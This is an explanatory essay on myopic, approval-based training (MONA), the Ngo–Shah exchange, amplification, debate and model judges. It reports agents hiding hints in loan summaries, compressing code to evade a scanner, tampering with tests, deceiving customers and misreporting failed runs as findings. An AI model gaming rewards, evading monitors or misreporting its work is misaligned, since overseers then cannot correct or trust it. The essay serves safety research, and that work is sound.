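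Training an ordinary agent for the same 1,536 steps would be a useful check. If it didn't hack either, the zero in the bottom row would not be evidence that MONA prevents hacking. Training with learned approval for a million steps would show whether the agent eventually does the task, starts to hack, or keeps failing. Even a good result would leave a practical problem. Classifiers that predict hacking need examples that somebody has already recognised as hacking, but MONA is meant for hacks that nobody recognises.

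### When a frozen model finishes the task

Hacking returned in the loan task when a frozen model's decisions, and not a prediction, determined the approval for each summary.

The reason applies well beyond loans. Training now favors actions that lead the frozen model to a high reward, so the agent can learn to use anything that influences that model. Suppose a gloomy or cheerful tone raises the share of the frozen model's decisions that match the data from 70% to 85%. The approval for a summary with the right tone then rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and training reinforces the tone although nobody judged it to be a good idea. The frozen model can't learn a code, but it can still react to hints.

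Ordinary agents seem to have started the same way. Early in training, an untrained copy of Gemini could make decisions from an agent's summaries almost as well as the agent could. Later, the agent had a clear advantage over the copy, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other. Using a frozen model prevents only the later stage.

This also limits the theorem that a MONA agent does at least as well as the overseer whose way of working determines its scores. The guarantee applies only to the reward the designer measures. In the loan task, that reward favours using nationality, so an agent can satisfy the theorem by doing what the designer didn't want.

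### Six ways to build approval

The MONA paper describes six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Approval from methods further down the list depends more on what actually happens and less on what the overseer understands.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
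| Predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may be wrong or easily persuaded |
| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finish the task in a simulator or in reality, and score the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
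| Let the agent finish the task in a simulator, and score the result | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| Let the agent finish the task in reality, and calculate its return | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting how useful an action will be, assuming the agent continues, will often be the best choice. This lets the agent do more than the overseer could, because an overseer can recognise a good plan without being able to carry it out. They count the test grader and the loan monitor as examples, although each checked a simple property that the researchers believed would help later, and neither really predicted anything.

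A stronger predictor would improve accuracy but could bring back the problem that MONA is meant to solve. An overseer might use a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, to forecast how much reward a loan summary would lead to. Traders might notice the hidden hint and correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would do well. To avoid this, the overseer would have to find out whether the plan is good and why, which is harder to do with a market than forecasting the reward.

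The rule against using outcomes also excludes an easy way to score steps automatically, which is to finish a task many times from the same point and count the successes. Such scores look like judgements about individual steps, but they contain the same information as the final reward. The rule is harder to apply to human overseers, because they learn from experience. An overseer who notices that an odd phrase in emails tends to precede good customer ratings may start to approve of it without understanding why it works. The ratings would then influence the agent through the overseer's approval, more slowly than in ordinary training but with a similar effect.

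### Foresight or hindsight

The online shop experiments by Liang and colleagues, however, are evidence for showing outcomes to the judge. Training on immediate ratings taught a chatbot to mislead customers, and showing the judge a simulated outcome largely corrected this. Farquhar and colleagues respond that these misleading answers are single-step hacks, since one answer is enough to earn the rating. They would keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with misleading answers through scalable oversight, giving overseers tools and assistance to judge work they couldn't judge alone. They worry that hindsight fixes an error overseers might learn to catch, but also rewards long plans that overseers can't learn to catch.

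Each experiment supports its own side partly because of how the researchers defined a good outcome. In the shop, a purchase was good if the product had the feature the customer needed, and the chatbot's persuasion couldn't change that. In the loan task, a decision was "correct" if it followed data the researchers had deliberately tied to nationality. Whether hindsight works well or fails depends on whether the outcome measure is right. In most real tasks, both the overseer's predictions and the outcome measure are somewhat wrong, and neither experiment covers that case.

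The shop contains a small example of the problem that MONA's designers worry about. The chatbot hid a cheaper dishwasher from a customer and still satisfied a judge who saw only the purchase. Showing the judge everything solved this, but that is possible only when somebody knows all that there is to show.

For a short task with a result that is easy to check and hard to fake, the evidence favours hindsight. If an overseer can find out tomorrow whether a television has 8K, there is no benefit in guessing today. The case for foresight is stronger for long tasks, where the agent has many chances to influence how people will later judge its work. That case is still mainly theoretical, because the experiments that support it have two steps or take place on a small grid. A designer can also combine the two by showing the overseer the immediate result of an action, such as whether a link opened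 the right page, but not how the whole task ended. The agent then has an incentive to influence only that page.

### How large a step should be

MONA prevents hacks that take several steps, so its protection depends on what the designer counts as a step. If the coding agent had submitted its tests and its program together for a single score, writing easy tests would have been a single-step hack, and MONA would have reinforced it.

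Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, as long as no single step could do unacceptable damage. Many tasks have a natural starting point, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website. For the office assistant, drafting an email might be a suitable step. Negotiating a whole contract would be too large, because the client could reply in too many ways for an overseer to judge, and one misjudged step could commit the company to a bad contract. Typing one word would be too small, because an overseer can't tell from one word whether the email will be any good. If an agent is very capable, even a short step might be dangerous, so there may be no step size that satisfies both conditions.

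Lengthening the optimisation horizon has a similar effect to enlarging the step. With a horizon of h steps, the agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + A

where A is now the overseer's prediction for everything after those h steps. At h = 1 this is MONA, and when h covers the whole task it is ordinary reinforcement learning. The discount factor γ also reduces the weight of later rewards, but only gradually, so a big enough reward in the distant future can still affect what the agent does now. A fixed horizon cuts off direct credit for everything beyond it. Some influence can remain when h is greater than 1, because later rewards shape the agent's later actions, and these affect the rewards inside the horizon.

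A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. The MONA paper gives a small decision problem in which an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91 and one with a two-step horizon earns −91, because the route that looks best over two steps ends badly. An agent with a short horizon can also carry out a long hack by accident, if the steps that set it up happen to look good for other reasons. The researchers could therefore prove that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but not that a MONA agent will never carry one out. They consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one found by search during training.

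### What MONA leaves untouched

In the coding task, the agent could also have cheated in a single step by writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The penalty on long programs discouraged this, but MONA did not. MONA also does not discourage a chatbot from agreeing with a user's mistaken belief because the user will like the reply. It allows overseers to ask the agent why an action is a good idea, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. The agent can then score well by giving persuasive but bad reasons.

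They argue that a single bad action is usually easier to detect and prevent than a plan spread over many. This is plausible for a program full of copied answers, which anyone reading the code can see. It is less reassuring for polished arguments, since raters in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted many wrong answers when they had only three minutes to check them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for addressing the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that overseers might be able to give good approval even to superhuman systems. However, it concedes that a very powerful agent could still exploit that approval.

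The other drawback is that MONA loses good plans that no overseer would have predicted, such as AlphaGo's 37th move. Giving them up makes more sense in business or research than in Go, because designers in those fields often can't tell a brilliant plan from one that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

### Whether the 2025 advice still holds

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train current systems with MONA. They thought people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, so better monitoring was worth trying first. They expected this to change as agents became more capable. In their example, a company trains an agent to make money, and the agent discovers that it can send out ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner that checks outgoing code would catch it. But if the company penalizes the agent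 for the scanner's warnings in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would give the agent no incentive to compress the code unless the overseer thought this was useful.

They still made one exception, for a developer who can't accept even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. That developer may need MONA for that purpose. The loan experiment also led them to warn against combining a monitor's penalties with full-horizon training unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning.

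Reward hacking, once mainly a concern about future systems, has since become a familiar problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the AI safety research institute MIRI, says that modern agents often cheat. They write programs that contain the answers to automated tests, or tamper with the tests. Some reason explicitly about how to fool the grader, and some cheat after being told not to, even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

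This weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't by itself make MONA the right remedy. MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, as copying answers into a program can, and people discovered the cases MIRI describes. Better tests and monitoring may address such cheating with less effort. MONA would help most with multi-step hacks that people don't detect, and we can't tell from reports of detected cheating how common those are.

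Developers also have little evidence about what they would give up by using MONA. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes myopic training with approval as one of the few methods of its kind that researchers have tested on frontier AI systems. The test it cites is in the MONA paper, whose language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of steps, and an overseer would have to predict the value of each one without seeing how the work turned out.

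## Who should do the predicting, and whether overseers can be helped

An overseer who predicts the value of every step takes over work that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does for itself. In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that this shift has major drawbacks and that nobody had shown a clear benefit. Rohin Shah defended the method in a long exchange that followed.

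### Ngo's case against handing over the prediction

Ngo argued that an overseer who gives approval has to foresee every mechanism they want the agent to learn to use, and so has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. A simple program can tell who has won a game of Go, and that was enough to train AlphaGo. He thought the work would have taken years or decades longer if its designers had first needed to understand the merits of each move. A speech is also easier to judge after the audience has reacted, and a business idea after somebody has tried it.

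Ngo accepted that plans lasting years require some foresight from the overseer, because nobody can wait that long to give feedback. But he expected most training to take place in simulation, where it is easy to see what happens next. He also expected many consequences to appear within minutes, as when a robot takes a wrong turn and has to go back.

He also showed that approval and reward can be converted into each other. If M(s, a) is the approval of action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows, the reward

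R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

has M as its optimal Q-function, where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. An ordinary agent that maximises the sum of these rewards therefore ends up with the same best policy as a myopic agent that maximises M. Applied to accurate approval in the email example, with γ at 0.9, the formula recovers the original rewards:

| Action | Approval | Best approval at the next step | Converted reward |
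|---|---|---|---|
| Send the unchecked price | 1.2 | −2 | 3 |
| Gather facts | 3.5 | 5 | −1 |
| Send the checked price | 5 | 0 (the task is over) | 5 |

Ngo's third argument was that myopic training doesn't produce an agent that thinks only about the present. If approval equals Q∗, an agent scores highest by choosing the action with the highest Q∗. The natural way to find that action is to consider what each one leads to, and the same reasoning helps an ordinary agent. Setting the discount factor to 0 changes how training assigns credit, but a designer can't infer from this that the trained agent makes no long-term plans.

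Ngo also doubted that the method would prevent manipulation. In his example, an agent writes a bestselling novel, receives approval one paragraph at a time, and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, so the overseer imagines the propaganda, is swayed by it and approves the paragraph that leads to it. An overseer with only a vague idea of the later chapters would avoid the propaganda, but couldn't reward a first paragraph for setting up a clever ending. Ngo conceded that an overseer might predict accurately enough to judge good plans but too roughly to be manipulated. He thought this unlikely because tasks such as building a rocket require more exact predictions than persuading somebody does.

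### What Shah accepted and what he defended

Shah agreed that approval is harder to give than a correct reward would be, that the conversion works at least when there are few actions, and that myopic training doesn't have to lead to myopic thinking. He disagreed about the conclusion to draw from these points. Somebody has to predict which actions will turn out well, since an overseer can't wait 100 years to score an action. If the agent predicts, people have to trust it to choose actions that they would consider good. In approval-based training, the overseer predicts, possibly with the agent's help.

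Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan score highest, whereas he thought a small error in approval was unlikely to do so. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles because this earned points. A person approving individual actions would not have approved of the circling. Shah admitted that a person giving rewards by hand would probably have stopped it too, but he thought people were better at approving of actions than at giving rewards.

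Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. An ordinary agent rewarded for each berry has a reason to gain power, because power helps it get more berries. An overseer who approves of whatever will produce the most berries gives a myopic agent the same reason. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo responded that an overseer who can notice this can also put a penalty for it in the reward.

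The conversion formula shows that a reward equivalent to good approval exists, but it doesn't show that a designer would have thought of it. Another participant pointed out that every policy, even a random one, is the best policy for some reward function, so we can infer little about the rewards people actually write from the fact that such a reward exists.

Experiments with human trainers give Shah some support, since agents that added up the trainers' praise as reward often went in loops. However, these trainers already knew the right route. Ngo agreed that approval comes naturally in such cases, but worried about agents that find strategies nobody has considered, because the overseer then doesn't know what the actions are worth.

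Shah also questioned whether people judge actions by predicting consequences. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. An overseer could likewise disapprove of lying to a client without predicting the lie's consequences. This plausibly explains how people rule actions out, but it helps much less with choosing between two honest emails, where the accuracy assumption still requires the overseer to rank the better one first.

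### One email, scored at three different times

Ngo and Shah's disagreement is clearest when an agent has sent an email and the overseer doesn't know whether it was a good idea. Under strictly myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email immediately, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning, as Ngo pointed out, lets them wait for the client's answer. Shah suggested that the overseer could instead wait until all the events have played out and then score each action separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia", because the agent still maximises one score at a time, but the scores reflect what happened afterwards.

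The difference matters when the overseer has misjudged the email. Suppose they wrongly believe nobody will notice the unchecked price, and give sending it 3 instead of 1.2. When the client complains, they recognise the problem and score that situation at −2. Converting these approvals into rewards does not correct the mistake. The formula gives sending a reward of 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, and the increase exactly offsets the later −2, so the ordinary agent still values sending at 3. To benefit from hindsight, the overseer has to deduct an extra 2 when the complaint arrives. The value of sending then falls to the correct value, 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2. Ngo had this kind of correction in mind when he said that ordinary training could make an overseer's evaluations more accurate.

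But the same kind of correction would also reward an odd phrase that happened to win the client's praise. Ngo pointed out that Shah's suggestion has this weakness too. If a series of actions deceives the overseer about the final result, an overseer who looks back from that result will approve of every action in the series. Shah replied that a designer worried about manipulation over some number of steps should score the agent's actions before it has taken that many. As with MONA's optimisation horizon, the designer would have to guess the number.

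Later evidence supports Ngo on this point. In the MONA loan task, hidden hints about nationality returned once approval depended on real decisions rather than a prediction. The shopping experiments support his other claim, that seeing outcomes can correct an overseer's bad predictions.

By the end, Shah accepted that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to judge actions by their consequences, but he expected that designers could make the overseer more capable than the agent. Ngo replied that he had mostly been considering that case too, and the answer would depend on how such an overseer worked.

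### An overseer who consults copies of the model

Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which builds a stronger overseer from a person and many copies of a model. To decide whether the assistant should check the price, the person might ask how likely the price on file is to be wrong, how the client would react to a wrong price, and how much an hour's delay would annoy them. Separate copies of the model answer these questions, and the person combines the answers into an approval score.

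The designer then trains a new model on the combined overseer's judgements, so that it can do alone what the person could do only with help. Next, the person consults copies of the new model. If each question splits into ten, the first combined overseer draws on ten answers. In the second round, each of the ten copies does the work of a person with ten helpers, so the final judgement draws on 100 basic answers. In the third round it draws on 1,000, though the person never combines more than ten at a time.

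This assumes that a judgement can be divided into parts that someone can understand separately and put back together, which is easier for a calculation than for a sense that a client is losing patience. It also assumes that training passes on the combined overseer's skill without adding faults. Errors matter a great deal if each answer depends on all those below it. With 100 basic answers, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. A participant in the 2020 exchange observed that independent errors in separate judgements would do little harm, but that a wrong conclusion about human values could spread through a large part of the tree.

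The overseer also has to know what the agent knows, which Christiano calls the problem of informed oversight. An assistant trained on years of orders might have learned that a certain supplier raises its prices every January. If the overseer can't find this out, they will see no point in an extra check in January, and the assistant gains nothing by using what it knows. Christiano acknowledged that overseers will sometimes have to approve an action only because similar actions have worked before. This can bring back the risks of judging by outcomes. In an example from the same discussion, somebody tries many ways of protecting a network and keeps whatever makes an imperfect alarm report no attacks, which may include a method that only fools the alarm.

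In a variant called imitative amplification, the model learns to copy what the combined overseer would do, and nobody scores its actions. Ngo accepted that his argument about manipulation might not apply to this variant, but he doubted that it would produce agents as capable as those produced by other methods.

### Two models arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as another way to help a judge who knows less than the models. For the email, one copy of a model might argue for sending the price at once and another for checking it first. They take turns trying to expose weaknesses in each other's case, and a person decides who is right. Training rewards the winner. If the first copy claims that the price on file is current, the second can point out that the supplier issued a new list last week, and the judge only has to look at the list. Shah described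 the judge and one debater together as the overseer of the other debater.

Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. It also requires a judge who can follow the decisive point, and some true arguments may be too long for that. A dishonest debater can exploit the judge's prejudices or build a case in which the judge can't find the error. Because training rewards a series of arguments, a debater can learn to use early turns to make the judge more receptive to later ones. Myopic optimisation doesn't prevent this kind of planning within the debate, but it still protects against long plans in the outside world, because the debaters gain nothing from what happens after the verdict.

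Ngo expected that debates about which action to take would work much better if the judge could refer to later outcomes. The judge can settle a dispute about the supplier's price list by reading it, but has to wait until next year to find out whether the client is still a customer.

### What a slower overseer can check

An overseer made of many model copies, or of a judge and two debaters, costs much more to run than the agent. Christiano proposed scoring fewer actions. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent, scoring every action multiplies the cost of training by 11, scoring one in ten doubles it, and scoring one in 100 adds 10%. The agent then has to learn from the scored cases how to behave in the unscored ones.

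A commenter also objected that an elaborate overseer is harder for an agent to copy than a simple reward function. The agent might learn an accurate internal version of a simple reward function and use it to compare many possible actions. Its version of the overseer would be rougher and take longer to consult, so it would compare fewer actions in the same time.

How much an agent loses by comparing fewer actions depends on how rare good actions are. Suppose it can compare 1,000 actions using a simple reward but only 100 using its model of the overseer, and that both give accurate scores. If the actions' values are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of 100 about 2.5, a moderate loss. But if only one action in 1,000 solves the problem, the chance of finding one falls from 63% to under 10%. Comparing fewer actions is therefore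 a smaller handicap in writing emails than in mathematical research. It may be worthwhile if the extra help for the overseer makes the scores much more accurate, and several recent experiments have tested whether it does.

### Debate with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each then chose between a true and a false statement on a narrower point, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only funded early research.

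In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. Other participants questioned a single adviser, also Claude, which argued for one of the two statements whether or not it was true. The participants then chose again.

| Help given | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
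| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from the weighted vote were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). The 16-point rise after debate is less impressive than it looks, because that group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit 53 of 92 judges answering correctly after debate and 39 of 80 after talking to the adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 92 judges, the true accuracy after debate could be from about 47% to 68%. The experiment is good evidence that debate can move people away from false beliefs, but not that it makes a single judge reliable.

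The judges were more often correct when they were confident. Across the debate and group discussion conditions, 61.3% of judgements made after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An overseer could therefore approve only when they feel sure, but this would leave nearly three-quarters of cases undecided. A quarter of the confident judgements would still be wrong, and training would tend to find the actions that overseers confidently misjudge.

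Group discussion did not improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, and was 62.2% after they discussed it. Voting was more accurate, perhaps because it combined opinions that people had formed separately. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes by regrouping judgements they had already collected, rather than by testing a separate group of people.

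*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study, had people judge claims about COVID-19. The judges had no access to the scientific articles, so they had to rely on what the debaters or a single adviser told them. An overseer is in a similar position when the agent has read far more than they have.

### Critics that help and advisers that mislead

An overseer may not need everything a debate contains. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a problem, a second criticise or endorse the solution, and a weaker third model judge whether it was correct. They compared this judge with one that heard only from the model that had written the solution. The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

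The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where it added 7 to 16 percentage points to a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from wrong solutions, which the judge accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. This kind of improvement is more valuable for approval-based training, because accepting a bad action teaches the agent to repeat it, while rejecting a good one only lowers performance. A single critique produced almost all of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

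In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those combinations also checked the work much less often after receiving the critic's opinion, which they treated as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions before relying on a critic, but five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

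These judges were all models. The paper also cites work from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped human evaluators find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise, so whether overseers gain from more capable models depends on which effect grows faster. The paper also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, which found that success rates fell in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

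One-sided advice can make an overseer's judgments worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with a more capable adviser and became less accurate as a result. We would expect this when an adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time and gets better at persuading. An overseer who asks an agent to explain its own proposed action runs the same risk.

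Even an AI assistant that isn't trying to persuade can lower people's accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examines fact-checkers who get help from an AI assistant on cases where it is less confident and does worse than people. Fact-checkers who copied its verdicts would make more mistakes. Others might benefit from the search results and quotations it had collected, or from spotting a fault in its reasoning, or they might ignore it. A designer who wants to keep people's judgement independent could show them the assistant's evidence before its verdict.

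*EduPanel* (2026) directly tests whether raters depend too much on an AI judge. Twelve experts scored teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then after seeing the AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had secretly changed some of those scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI judge could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. A designer of approval-based training could run the same test with actions whose value is already known, and measure how often overseers follow bad advice.

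### Models as raters

The easiest way to help overseers is to have a model give the approval instead. A model can score millions of actions, which no person could do, and can read every line of a long file each time. But it may lack the judgement the person was meant to provide.

Debate did little to help the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested. When the researchers gave the judges no artificial prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

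Adding more judges didn't reliably help either. In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave up a correct view 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of one model showed no gain, perhaps because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

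Models also favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did, and favoured answers from other models in its family by about as much. Removing the scoring guide did not weaken the effect. Showing judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to help.

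*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same tendency. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the study compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse, so designers can't count on the next generation of models to be fairer raters.

Self-preference does not always damage approval-based training, because a myopic agent only compares the actions open to it. Suppose a model approver adds 1 to the value of anything the office assistant does itself. Sending the unchecked price rises from 1.2 to 2.2 and gathering facts from 3.5 to 4.5, so their order stays the same. The bias matters if the assistant can also pass the message to a colleague who knows the client, which is worth 4 and gets no bonus. The assistant then gathers facts, rated 4.5, when it should have passed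 the message on. A model that rates its own kind too highly may therefore be least reliable in judging when an agent should ask a person for help.

Models can also misread their own results. Epoch AI, a research group, has been testing whether models can do its employees' jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round, which covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An approver with the same blind spot would have encouraged the agent to repeat the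 mistake.

### Checking an answer and foreseeing a result

None of these experiments measured whether help makes people better at predicting an action's long-run consequences. In all of them, there was already a correct verdict when the judge gave an opinion. Carro and colleagues asked about settled facts, Elasky and colleagues' judges assessed finished programs and puzzle solutions, the medical study compared finished answers, and Epoch's staff graded completed work against a list of requirements.

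This difference affects how much a helper can contribute. A critic of a program can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can run the program to check, but a critic who says that an email will lose the company a client next year has no comparable test to offer. The critic can still help by pointing to a fact the overseer has missed, such as an earlier complaint from the same client, because many bad predictions start from a wrong belief about the present. But if two debaters agree on every present fact and still disagree about what will happen, the judge has to rely on whichever forecast sounds more convincing.

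A direct test would have some overseers choose between two actions with help from a critic or a debate, and others choose without it. People would then carry out both actions to see which was better. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 356 judgements in each group. If both groups judged the same 356 decisions, people would have to carry out 712 actions. The research projects that Si and colleagues had people carry out took 103 hours each on average. If each action took that long, the test would require about 73,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work for one person. Researchers could run the test for decisions whose outcomes are known within a day. For longer ones, they would have to rely on simulators, or on past cases in which somebody happened to try both options.
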